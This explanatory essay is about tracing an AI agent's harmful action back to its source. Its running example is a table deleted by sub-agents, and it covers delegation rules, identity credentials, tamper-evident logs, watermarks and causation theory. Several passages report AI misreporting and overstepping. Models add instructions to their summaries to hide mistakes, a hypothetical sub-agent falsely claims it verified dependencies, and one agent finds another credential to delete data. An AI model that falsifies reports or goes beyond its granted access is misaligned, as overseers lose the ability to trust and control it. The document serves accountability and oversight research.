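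When the inserted text contradicted its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method. It never disowned its own text, so on these figures a denial is strong evidence of tampering. A claim of authorship is only weak evidence that an entry is genuine. If half of all entries were false and the model caught 35% of them, 39% of the entries it claimed would still be false (0.65 ÷ 1.65). More direct prompting improved detection, and with the strongest prompt the model caught 95% of the tampered reasoning.

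A model can also reject a false entry's content without identifying the entry as false. In 28% of cases with the invented earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without reporting any tampering. An investigator who saw only its later behaviour might conclude that its preference had changed.

The results are less reassuring for agents at work. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of software repair tasks and asked each model whether it had produced them. Some, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all of them, including most of its own successes. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers. When the researchers replaced a turn in a conversation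 and only asked models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the change. An agent that loads a false memory entry will therefore probably act on it without comment.

Other evidence suggests that models infer authorship from available cues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that a text's style affects a model's internal representation of who wrote it more than its label does. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested six models from five developers in a guessing game that gave one role to the writer of a certain message. Editing a model's internal marker of a message's source changed how often the model took that role, even though nobody had asked who wrote the message.

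Models do no better when they judge a text on its own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written various texts. Most rarely answered yes, and most scored below the 90% baseline, which is what a model would score by always answering no if one text in ten were its own. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did little better than guess. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy varied widely with the format of the test, and that models tended to claim as their own the texts they judged to be better. But in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, detected their own text significantly better than text from other models of the same generation.

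Better self-recognition may come with newer models or more training, but like fingerprinting, it would identify the model and not the copy.

### Keeping the author with the entry

It is more reliable for software to record the source of each entry when an agent writes it. The February note could have included the instance that wrote it, the log search it relied on, the thirty days that search covered and the time of writing. The memory system should fill in the instance and the time itself, since an agent that writes its own name in a note may have inherited that name with the rest of its context. The software must also load these details with the text. If they stay in the database, they may help an investigator after the deletion, but B will still read only that the table is unused.

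If the details had been in its context, B might have noticed that thirty days was too short a period or that the search was two months old, though it might also have ignored the details. Either way, the engineers could have traced the mistake to a specific search and the process that ran it, then looked for other notes that relied on similar searches.

Summarising can undo this. Suppose the memory system stores the full entry, and in March another agent condenses forty entries into a page. The entry about the table is reduced to its name and a note that it is unused. If the system treats the page as a new entry, it will correctly record the March agent as the page's author and March as its date. An investigator who relies on those fields to trace the search will question the wrong process, and B will mistake the February search for a March one.

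The system can keep the original entries and link each line of a summary to its sources. This works well when a line restates one entry. When a line combines several, the links show only which entries a detail might have come from, and the model may have added something that none of them contains. An investigator would then have to compare the line with each original, which is possible only if nobody deleted the originals to save space.

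## If one agent delegates to another, which of them caused the result?

Usually both agents caused the result. In the deleted-table case, B told S to "delete the unused table" and S sent the command. Suppose for now that the operator never started A and C, so no other agent was about to delete the table. S would have had no reason to delete the table without B's instruction, and the table would still be there if S hadn't sent the command. The but-for test therefore counts both agents as causes.

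That answer is correct, but the engineers can't tell from it what to fix. If B gave a bad instruction, replacing S will not prevent the next accident, and if S misread a good one, there may be nothing wrong with B. To find out which happened, the engineers have to look at what passed between the two agents.

### What B hands over and what comes back

B's instruction combined an order with a false claim that the table was unused, so S could follow the instruction perfectly and still do damage. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5.5* advises people who build coding agents to be explicit about delegation to sub-agents, what finished work must achieve, and when the agent should continue or ask for help. B's instruction covered none of these. B didn't ask S to check whether anything had read the table, or tell S what to do if something had.

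The software then determines how much of B's context S receives. S received only the instruction, so it could not know that the claim came from an old note. A sub-agent that lacks context can look careless when it is only uninformed. Seeing the note would have helped S very little, because the note omitted the thirty-day limit of the search it was based on.

S also needed permission to act, and the shared account it used could delete any table in the database. If the company had given S an account that could only read data, the deletion would have failed whatever B had written. Broad permissions increase the damage that a mistake at any other step can do, though they don't make an agent delete anything.

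Next, S makes its own choices and can misread the instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. S would have made a similar mistake if B had meant a different table.

S can also do something nobody asked for, such as deleting the table's backup to save space. It is hard to say where this kind of initiative begins, because delegation depends on some of it. If B had to spell out every detail, it might as well do the job itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent should fill in details its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling the side effects.

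Finally, S sends B a summary. Suppose S writes that it removed the table after confirming that nothing depended on it, though it hadn't confirmed this. The report can't have caused the deletion, which had already happened. But B may then tell the company that nothing is wrong, and the company may let the last backup expire.

Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, some models added instructions to their task summaries to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour, such as inventing missing historical data. The models were summarizing their own progress, not reporting to an orchestrator, but an orchestrator that sees only a sub-agent's summary could not easily notice similar concealment.

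### Replacing one part at a time

The engineers can test these explanations by running the delegation again with one part changed. They load a copy of the old database into an isolated environment, restore S to its state just before the instruction arrived, and see whether it deletes the table. They need many runs of each version, because random sampling can lead the same agent to act differently each time. Suppose they get these results, which are invented:

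| What the engineers change | Deletions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 |
| Instruction: "delete the table if no report has read it in the past year" | 1 |
| Context: S also receives the note | 19 |
| Context: S also receives the note and its thirty-day limit | 12 |
| Sub-agent: an instance of a different model replaces S | 18 |

The other model deletes the table almost as often as S, so S was not unusually careless. Adding the note changes nothing, since it only repeats what B had claimed. The thirty-day limit helps somewhat, but a better instruction helps far more, so the engineers should start by improving how B writes instructions.

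If the different model had deleted the table in only one run, either a better instruction or a different sub-agent would have been enough to save the table, and more runs would not show which agent was at fault. The company would have to decide whether S was entitled to rely on what B told it. We expect a demolition crew to look inside a building even when the owner says it is empty, and it seems reasonable to expect something similar of an agent that deletes data.

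The result also depends on the replacement the engineers choose. If they replace B's instruction with "do nothing", the table will survive every run, but they will learn only that S acts on its instructions. They should compare B's instruction with another that B could sensibly have given for the same job.

Replacing S doesn't show whether S misread the instruction or took unwanted initiative, because both faults come from S. Suppose S deleted the backup too. The engineers can keep S and give it an instruction that names the table and rules out any other change. If S leaves the backup alone, the original wording was probably too vague. If S still deletes it, S is more likely to be at fault. To test the report, they can send B an accurate summary and see whether B now warns the company.

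All of this requires the exact text that S received and a saved state to restart S from. If the company kept neither, the engineers can only guess at what they are replacing.

### Whether S had to do what B asked

So far, S has been a sub-agent that B created for one job. B wrote S's instruction, and the company's software supplied its context and permissions, so the company can inspect and rerun everything.

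Suppose instead that S belongs to an outside contractor and was already running when B contacted it. S then has its own operator, standing instructions and memory, and the fault could be in an instruction that B never received. The company's engineers can test different versions of B's message, but they need the contractor's help to change anything else.

B might also have asked A, a copy with the same job and no duty to obey B. If A would not otherwise have deleted the table, B's request is still a but-for cause of the deletion. But A had no reason to treat the request as an order, so the engineers would want to know why it complied.

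Developers have begun to write rules for these situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, allows another AI to be one of Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. A Claude instance that directs others as sub-agents acts as their operator or user. So if B and S both ran Claude, S should give B's instruction about as much weight as it would give a human's in the same role.

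S does not have the same authority over B. Anthropic wants an orchestrator to treat what its sub-agents return as information, so if S's summary included "now delete the archive as well", B should not take that as a command. An agent that represents somebody else is a "non-principal agent", even if it is another instance of Claude. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it is courteous too, but need not follow its instructions. This applies to the contractor's agent, and presumably also to a peer like A, unless the operator has given A some authority.

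These rules are still not very detailed. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the constitution doesn't really consider communication between agents or between models. Anthropic says it will probably provide more detailed guidance for systems in which several models work together.

Under OpenAI's rules, a message's authority depends on how it is labelled. The 2025 version ranks messages from OpenAI first, then the developer's, then the user's. The model's own messages and its tool results have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. The application sets the label, so B's sentence could reach S as a user's message, which S should normally follow, or as a tool result, which S should not treat as an order. An engineer who reads only the text of B's message would therefore not know whether S was supposed to obey it.

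*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 update added a rule that GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If the company had barred B from deleting tables, and B had passed the job to S because S was allowed to delete them, B would have broken this rule even though S sent the command.

S would not be excused either. Anthropic tells Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harm their instructions could do. Under the updated Model Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that models should also distinguish what a user said from what they inferred. B's instruction blurred that distinction, because nobody at the company had said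 the table was unused. On my reading, these rules make B responsible for giving the instruction and S responsible for carrying it out.

OpenAI also changed how it classifies risks. The 2025 list separated misaligned goals, which included misunderstanding a task, from execution errors, where a model understands the task but does it badly. According to Mowshowitz, the new list has third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The new list is better for working out which party a failure came from, but it groups misunderstandings with execution errors. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. That seems right for repairing a sub-agent, since clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding but are unlikely to fix an execution error.

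Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) evaluates how closely models follow such rules and notes that significant gaps remain, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. So the engineers can't conclude that S checked the table just because its developer's rules called for caution.

### Permission to act and causing the act

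Whether an agent was allowed to do something is a separate question from whether it caused the outcome. The shared account allowed both S and B to delete the table, but only S sent the command. A list of the agents that could have deleted the table therefore doesn't show which one did.

An agent can also cause something it had no permission to do. At PocketOS, the coding agent's request caused the data loss whether or not anyone had authorized it. The agent's valid token shows that it had technical access, but not that anyone had agreed to the deletion.

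Even explicit permission has limits that access controls might not enforce. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the updated Model Spec in which a user allows an agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the agent should stop and check. Suppose it pays anyway and the money goes to a fraudster. The agent and the fraudster both caused the payment, but the user never meant to permit such a payment.

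In another example, a user asks ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and the model is not allowed to invent a death in the family. If a sub-agent invented one, the user's request would have led to the lie, but that alone would not mean the user had authorized it.

Granting permission can be a cause. If the company had not let S use the shared account, S could not have deleted the table. The engineers should read the company's instructions and access rules to find out what it permitted. They should then remove the permission in a test to see whether granting it made a difference. S might simply fail, or it might find another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

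### How people divide causality between a human and an AI

Non-engineers will often judge such cases by intuition, and intuitions about causation can influence courts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a series of online experiments on these intuitions. Participants in Britain and the United States read a story in which a human and an AI both contributed to a theft from bank accounts. They then rated the human and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the theft, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the theft would have been without each.

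In Study 1, 50 people read about an AI that chooses to hack bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. On average, they gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and the user 42. They may have rated the AI higher because it acted last, but it was also the only one that chose to do something wrong.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided, with just over 50 people reading each version. When the AI chose the method, it was rated 80 and the user 51. The ratings were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal, after deciding that money would bring it influence. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the ratings reversed, with the user at 82 and the AI at 62.

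Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. About 80 people read each version. These are the average causal ratings, with those from Study 2 for comparison:

| What the instructor asks for | Human instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, human hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | Human 82, AI 62 | Human 84, AI 56 |
| Money, by any method | Human 51, AI 80 | Human 93, AI 27 |

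When the instructor asked only for money, people gave the higher rating to whichever party did the hacking. When the instructor ordered the hacking, they rated the human higher, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

Study 4 added the AI's developer to the story. In one version the developer ignored a failed safety test, and in the other it never ran one. People rated the developer as highly causal in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

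Study 5 is the closest to B and S, because one part of the AI directs another. A language model turns the user's request into steps, and a separate tool carries them out. About 80 people read each version. When the user asked only for money, the tool scored 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 89, and the difference between the tool (57) and the language model (52) was not statistically significant.

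### Whether these judgements are a bias

People have good reason to rate the executor higher when it chooses the method. Many users ask for ways to make money, and most assistants would not rob a bank in response. The engineers' replacement test would probably support the ratings in this case, because a more cautious AI might not have committed the theft, even though replacing the user with another who made the same request would probably change nothing.

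The ratings are harder to justify when the instructor orders the hacking. When a human gave the order, participants thought that removing either party would have made the theft about equally unlikely, yet they rated the human 20 points more causal than the other party. Their ratings can't have depended only on whether each party made a difference. They also blamed the human far more, by 87 to 47, so blame may have influenced their causal ratings.

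Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having less autonomy than a human. On this view, an AI given an order is more like a tool, while a human given the same order by an AI could easily refuse. This difference would matter if it held for the AI in question, which an investigator can test. If a model refuses the same order in half of all runs, its compliance was not automatic, and replacing it with a stricter model might have prevented the harm. People might still have good reasons to blame the human more, but they would be wrong to treat the model as if it had simply passed the order along.

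The result of Study 5 looks most like a bias toward blaming the executor. The language model planned the hacking and directed every step, but people rated the tool higher when the user had asked only for money. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because the tool was closer to the outcome. They note that in earlier experiments with two humans, people also tended to pick the one who carried out the act. If the engineers had followed this intuition in the deleted-table case, they might have fixed S and left B to write the same kind of instruction to its next sub-agent.

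Describing the AI as two parts also changed how people judged the user. The user who asked only for money got a causal rating of 51 when the story described one AI and 25 when it described a language model and a tool, although the user did the same thing in both. I see no good reason for that drop. The participants were rating a short story online, and jurors hearing evidence might react differently. If they reacted the same way, a defendant who had given a careless order might look less responsible just because a lawyer described the agent as a chain of sub-agents.

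## Which records allow an action to be traced back to its source?

Tracing the deletion back to the company's request takes more than one kind of record, because each kind covers a different part of the path. The company's log contains the command, its time and the name of the shared account. It doesn't show which instance sent the command, who gave that instance the job or what information the decision relied on. The engineers also can't be sure that the log is unedited.

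Other records can fill these gaps, but most of them work only if the company sets them up before anything goes wrong.

### An identifier for each instance

The simplest addition is a unique name for each running process. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of an identifier, which refers to only one instance, and attributes, which are facts about that instance, such as its operator or past incidents. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of one Boeing 747. If the database had logged an identifier with each command, the engineers would have known at once which process deleted the table. Internet addresses are a weaker substitute because they may not reliably identify an instance (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). A, B and C, for example, could all be running on one machine and share an address.

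When an agent splits into branches, Chan and colleagues recommend giving each branch its own ID, linked to its ancestor's. The engineers could then follow the links from A, B or C back to the agent they were copied from, and to the note they all inherited. Links can also connect an agent to the sub-agents it starts. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls, possibly through several AI companies. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

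Restarts are harder to handle. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded instance should keep the original's ID, because the original's history helps others judge how it may behave. But this would complicate an investigation. If the operator restored B from the morning's saved state, the log would show one name for two processes, only one of which gave S the job. Their alternative is a new ID linked to the old one, which preserves the history and keeps the processes apart. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) similarly requires that an agent restored from an earlier version get a new number, even if its files are identical to the old ones.

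An ID is useful only if it belongs to the process that presents it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Digital signatures help against forgery. The issuer signs the ID with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a user can still avoid the ancestor link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, since an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed.

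### Credentials that name the agent and its principal

An instance's identifier doesn't show who the instance was working for or what it was allowed to do. Credentials could show both, but many organisations use credentials that don't even distinguish one agent from another. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate parties with their own identities.

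*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens, which are small digital documents that a program presents with its request. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which lists what the agent may do on the user's behalf and when that permission ends. A database could check that the three match before it acts, then log both names. If the agent instead used the user's password to delete a table, the log would record the deletion under the user's name.

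Existing standards can do part of this. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program act for a user at another service without the user's password. Its token exchange extension includes an actor field, so a token can name both the company, whose permission is in use, and B, which is using it. One actor field can contain another, so a token for S could name S as the current actor and B as the previous one.

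A service that receives a list of names still has to verify it. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard could verify a chain of several steps. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, would require services to check every link in the chain. It would also bar an agent from passing on more permission than it had.

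Other standards were at different stages when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed them in April 2026. SPIFFE, the most mature, issues a short-lived certificate to a running process after checking its properties. It can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances of one agent, but it doesn't show who delegated their tasks. A draft submitted to the IETF, which writes internet standards, combined existing standards for use with agents, but some of its security sections were unfinished. The OpenID Foundation's proposal relied on asking people for consent, which is too slow for agents that make many requests. NIST had published a concept paper with five areas of focus and no instructions for implementing them.

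### A complete record of the deletion

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents as they run, requires six fields in every entry of a trace:

α = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

For the deletion, the company's record might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | Chain from the principal to the acting agent | Company → B → S |
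| planner | Agent that selected the action | B |
| executor | Agent that issued the command | S |
| tool | Tool that the executor called | Database connection, "delete table" |
| auth | Permission that everyone in the chain has | Delete any table |
| C_eval | Rules the system checked, with results | None |

With this record, the engineers would know that B chose the deletion and S carried it out. If S had also deleted the backup on its own initiative, the entry for that action would name S as both planner and executor.

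The authority field contains only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. If B could delete any table but S could delete only temporary ones, the field would contain only permission to delete temporary tables, and this deletion would fail. Adding another agent can reduce the permissions but never increase them. In the example, B and S used the same account, so this rule would have made no difference. The empty last field means that the system had no rule requiring somebody to approve the deletion.

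Besanson keeps the entries in a tree. S's entries branch from the point where B gave it the job, and if S had used another agent, that agent's entries would branch from S's. An orchestrator that kept only a summary of its sub-agents' work would lose this structure. Besanson uses the term "attribution dilution" for a long chain in which every action has a named agent but the connection to the original principal is too obscure to follow.

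Besanson also wrote a program that checks whether a trace follows the format. It found no structural errors in the traces from 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, each with 1,000 orders. This shows that software can check the format of such records automatically, but a correctly formatted record can still name the wrong agent.

### What the decision relied on

The SARC record leads from S to B to the company without mentioning the February note, because none of its six fields is for information that an agent used. This is a common gap. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer the connections.

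A provenance graph records them directly. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard has three kinds of item: entities, such as files; activities, such as a search; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. Arrows show how they relate. For the deleted table, the graph would contain these connections:

- The February search used thirty days of database logs and produced the note.
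- The April session used the note, and the operator's saved state came from that session.
- B's planning used the saved state and produced the instruction to S.
- S's work used the instruction and produced the command.
- S acted on behalf of B, and B acted on behalf of the company.

The engineers can follow the graph back from the command to the search that misled everyone. They can also follow it forward from the note to A and C and to any other plan that relied on it, which helps with repair because those plans may be wrong too. Tracing in either direction depends on the memory system having kept the note's author and sources.

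A graph can also contain too many connections. B's context included the note and perhaps hundreds of other items, and the graph would connect all of them to B's plan. Each connection shows only that the item was available to B. To find out whether the item changed what B did, the engineers would have to run B again without it.

### Protecting the log from changes

None of these records is much use if somebody can quietly rewrite it. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

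- **Level 0:** Anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** The system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries, but nothing ties the contents of one entry to the next.
- **Level 2:** Each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. If somebody edits entry 40, it no longer matches the hash in entry 41.
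- **Level 3:** The logging system also signs entries, so that an outsider can check them without trusting the company.

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters because someone who controls the whole log could edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, but couldn't forge the signatures without the private key. A signed log can still omit an action that never reached the logging system. Signing a log after an incident doesn't protect against earlier changes, because the signature covers only what the log contained at that moment.

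This protection need not slow agents down much. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a tool that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

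Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep protected records. Aegis's records are less satisfactory for attribution, because they identify the agent that made the call and its session but not the full chain of delegation. In the deleted-table case, they would probably have identified S but not led the engineers to B.

### Measuring how much a record contains

Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor needs from a record. Suppose the company's log is an ordinary database table that its engineers can edit. It would do badly on most of them:

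| Dimension | What the auditor asks | The company's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Shows the command and its time |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context did it happen? | Omits B's handover to S |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Shows only the shared account |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Has no protection against edits |

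A policy check has three possible results: the agent obeyed the rule, the agent broke it, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. If a company requires a person to approve deletions but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether a given deletion broke the rule.

Responsibility attribution has two measures. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the principal. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the agent that acted.

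Suppose S carried out ten actions, each with a chain of three links: S, B and the company. The record has the full chain for six of them and names only S for the other four. Then:

- attribution completeness = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6
- attribution chain depth = (6 × 3 + 4 × 1) ÷ 10 = 2.2

The company's real log would score zero on both measures for the deletion, because the count starts from the agent that acted and the shared account hides that first link. Everyone knows the last link, but that doesn't raise the score. Completeness also gives every action the same weight, so a log with full chains for nine harmless queries and no chain for the deletion would score 0.9.

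There is less evidence about how well real systems keep such records. Nian and colleagues ran their own scanner on six prominent open-source agent projects, and it reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the problems involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

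That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scanner looked for security problems and did not measure the five dimensions. The total may also include many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version on another agent system, OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't fully audited any deployed system.

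### When the log is missing

Sometimes there is no log to examine. People copy agents' output into emails and reports, and the text loses its connection to the system that produced it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text itself could carry a record of which agent wrote each part.

One method gives each agent a watermark with its own secret key. The key and the last few tokens determine which tokens the agent favours next. An auditor who has all the keys can move a window along the finished text and score how well each agent's pattern fits. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the best-fitting agent changes, and attributes each stretch of text to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

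The researchers tested this method on text from groups of four, five or six agents, connected in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for two older watermarking schemes and 73% to 77% for the best method without a watermark. Language models asked to identify the agents from the text alone got fewer than a third right.

A second experiment tested how well three existing methods could identify the agent responsible for a failed task from its transcript. They chose the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcript included the agents' names, but in only 0% to 4% without the names. Using the watermark to recover the names raised accuracy to between 22% and 24%. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable for assigning blame.

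The experiments also assumed that every agent cooperated. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the watermark, and the researchers didn't test the method against people trying to remove or forge it. The watermark would be little help in the deleted-table case, because a command of a few words is too short to show a clear pattern.

### What a real agent leaves behind

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves behind. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands and edit files. The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after.

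One method divides an investigation into five phases. The investigator first establishes which model the agent used and what it could do, then uses the agent's memory files to reconstruct what it knew. The third phase covers what the user asked and could see. In the fourth, the investigator builds a timeline of the agent's actions, and in the fifth, tries to link each action to its origin.

Tracing an action to its source relies mostly on the session transcript, where every tool call has an identifier that matches it to its result. The investigator starts at the call and works backwards. A Telegram message in the transcript includes the sender's name and account number, so the investigator may be able to connect the action to a particular person's request. The model's recorded reasoning may mention a memory entry. If no message came before the action, the history of scheduled tasks may show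 that a timer started it.

Tracing a sub-agent's actions takes more care because OpenClaw stores the parent's instruction in the sub-agent's transcript under the label "user". If S had been an OpenClaw sub-agent, its transcript would seem to show a person ordering the deletion. To trace the order to B, the engineers would have to look in B's transcript for the call that created S, or in the session index, which may name S's parent.

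Some of this evidence doesn't last. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, and it may remove a sub-agent from its list of runs about an hour after creating the entry. While these records exist, they can be checked against other sources. For example, a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript.

The most serious gap in the records is the context, which OpenClaw assembles for each request but doesn't save. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it included, though the list may be missing or cover only the latest request. Investigators can reconstruct earlier versions of a memory file from the agent's own edits, but the transcript won't show changes the user made in a text editor. Investigators may therefore know that an agent loaded a file without knowing what the file contained at the time.

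The model's reasoning can't reliably fill this gap. Some providers return only a summary of it, and models often leave out things that influenced their answers. Running the agent again may not help either. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check regularly. They conclude that even reconstructing all the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation for what an agent did.

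### Privacy and gaps between organisations

A company could solve the context problem by saving every request exactly as its software sends it to the model, but it would then have a large store of customers' messages, documents and possibly passwords. Nian and colleagues note that such detailed records can conflict with privacy rules like the EU's GDPR, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers also carry a risk, because outsiders could use a long-lived agent's ID to follow its activities across services, much as cookies track people across websites.

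One compromise is to put a hash of each context in the permanent log and keep an encrypted copy of the text for a limited time. An auditor who obtains the text can check it against the hash. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so once the company deletes the text, investigators can no longer read it. Nian and colleagues list several such techniques but don't establish which would keep enough detail for an audit.

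When agents from two companies work together, each company usually has only part of the record. If S belonged to a contractor, the company's log would end with B's message and the contractor's would begin with S receiving it, so the two companies could dispute what the message contained. They could prevent this by having B sign the message, giving the job an identifier, and storing the signed message and the identifier in both logs.

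That would settle what passed between B and S, but the company would still need the contractor's records to learn what S did next. The contractor might refuse to share them because they could contain other customers' data. One open problem in *Auditable Agents* is how several parties can reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record.

### When a copy inherits the signing key

Having each agent sign its commands does not always solve the shared-account problem, because a signature shows only that the signer had the private key. If the original agent's key was in its saved state, A, B and C all have it, and a command from any of them will have a valid signature.

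The signature matches all three copies equally well, as a writing style would. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes the same problem with identifiers. If somebody copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies have the same identifier.

If each copy derives a new key from the one it inherited, the new key can show that one agent descends from another, but it can't prove which process is the child. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which describes an agent with an identity on a public blockchain, includes a way to derive a child's key from its parent's. Anyone who has copied the parent's key can derive the same child key.

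Each instance of an agent needs a new key, created after copying. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, a trusted component called a kernel generates a new pair of keys when an operator registers an agent. In *AgentKernel* (2026), the kernel also holds the private key. The agent can request a signature but can never read the key, so a copy of the agent's files would not contain it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) keeps keys in hardware and links each action to the credential used and the person who authorised it.

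If copies A, B and C run on one server and the same chip signs for all of them with one key, the signature identifies only the server, even if the key is protected from theft. To show which copy acted, the component that signs has to tell the three processes apart and use a different key for each.

Zhu and Wang also propose dividing the original's permissions among its copies. In their example, an agent that may spend 100 units splits into two. If each copy inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200. Their protocol instead shuts out the original and activates the copies in a single step, giving each a share of the remaining budget. It can also limit a particular permission to at most one copy.

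This could make attribution much easier. If the company had let only A delete tables, and every command had gone through the system that enforces this rule, any successful deletion would have come from A. Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test runs. But it didn't verify who was making each request, so a real version would still need separate keys.

An operator could also copy the saved state and start another instance without registering it. If the kernel holds the keys, that instance can't sign anything, and a database that requires signatures will reject its commands. With the company's shared account, the same instance could have deleted the table, and the engineers would have investigated only the four they knew about.

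## How can the cause be picked out when several copies would have done the same?

Even if complete records show the engineers that B gave the job to S and that S sent the command, the but-for test fails. A and C had also planned to delete the table, so if either B or S had not acted, A or C would have deleted it a little later. Removing A or C changes nothing either, since neither reached the table. By this test, none of the four processes caused the loss.

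The inherited note still passes the test, since no copy would have planned the deletion without it. But identifying the note doesn't tell the engineers which process deleted the table, which is what they asked.

### Preemption and overdetermination

The deleted table is a case of preemption, in which one event causes an outcome before an alternative can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy, who both have perfect aim, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but nearly everyone still wants to say that Suzy broke it.

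In overdetermination, by contrast, several events are each enough to produce the outcome, and none does so before the others. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. The deleted table would be a similar case if S could delete a table as soon as one copy approved, and A, B and C all approved at the same moment.

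The but-for test fails in both cases, but only the preemption case has a single cause to find. B's instruction led to the deletion and A's plan didn't, whether or not anyone can prove it. When three approvals arrive together, no fact singles out one of them as the cause, so better logs won't help identify one.

### Holding fixed what did not happen

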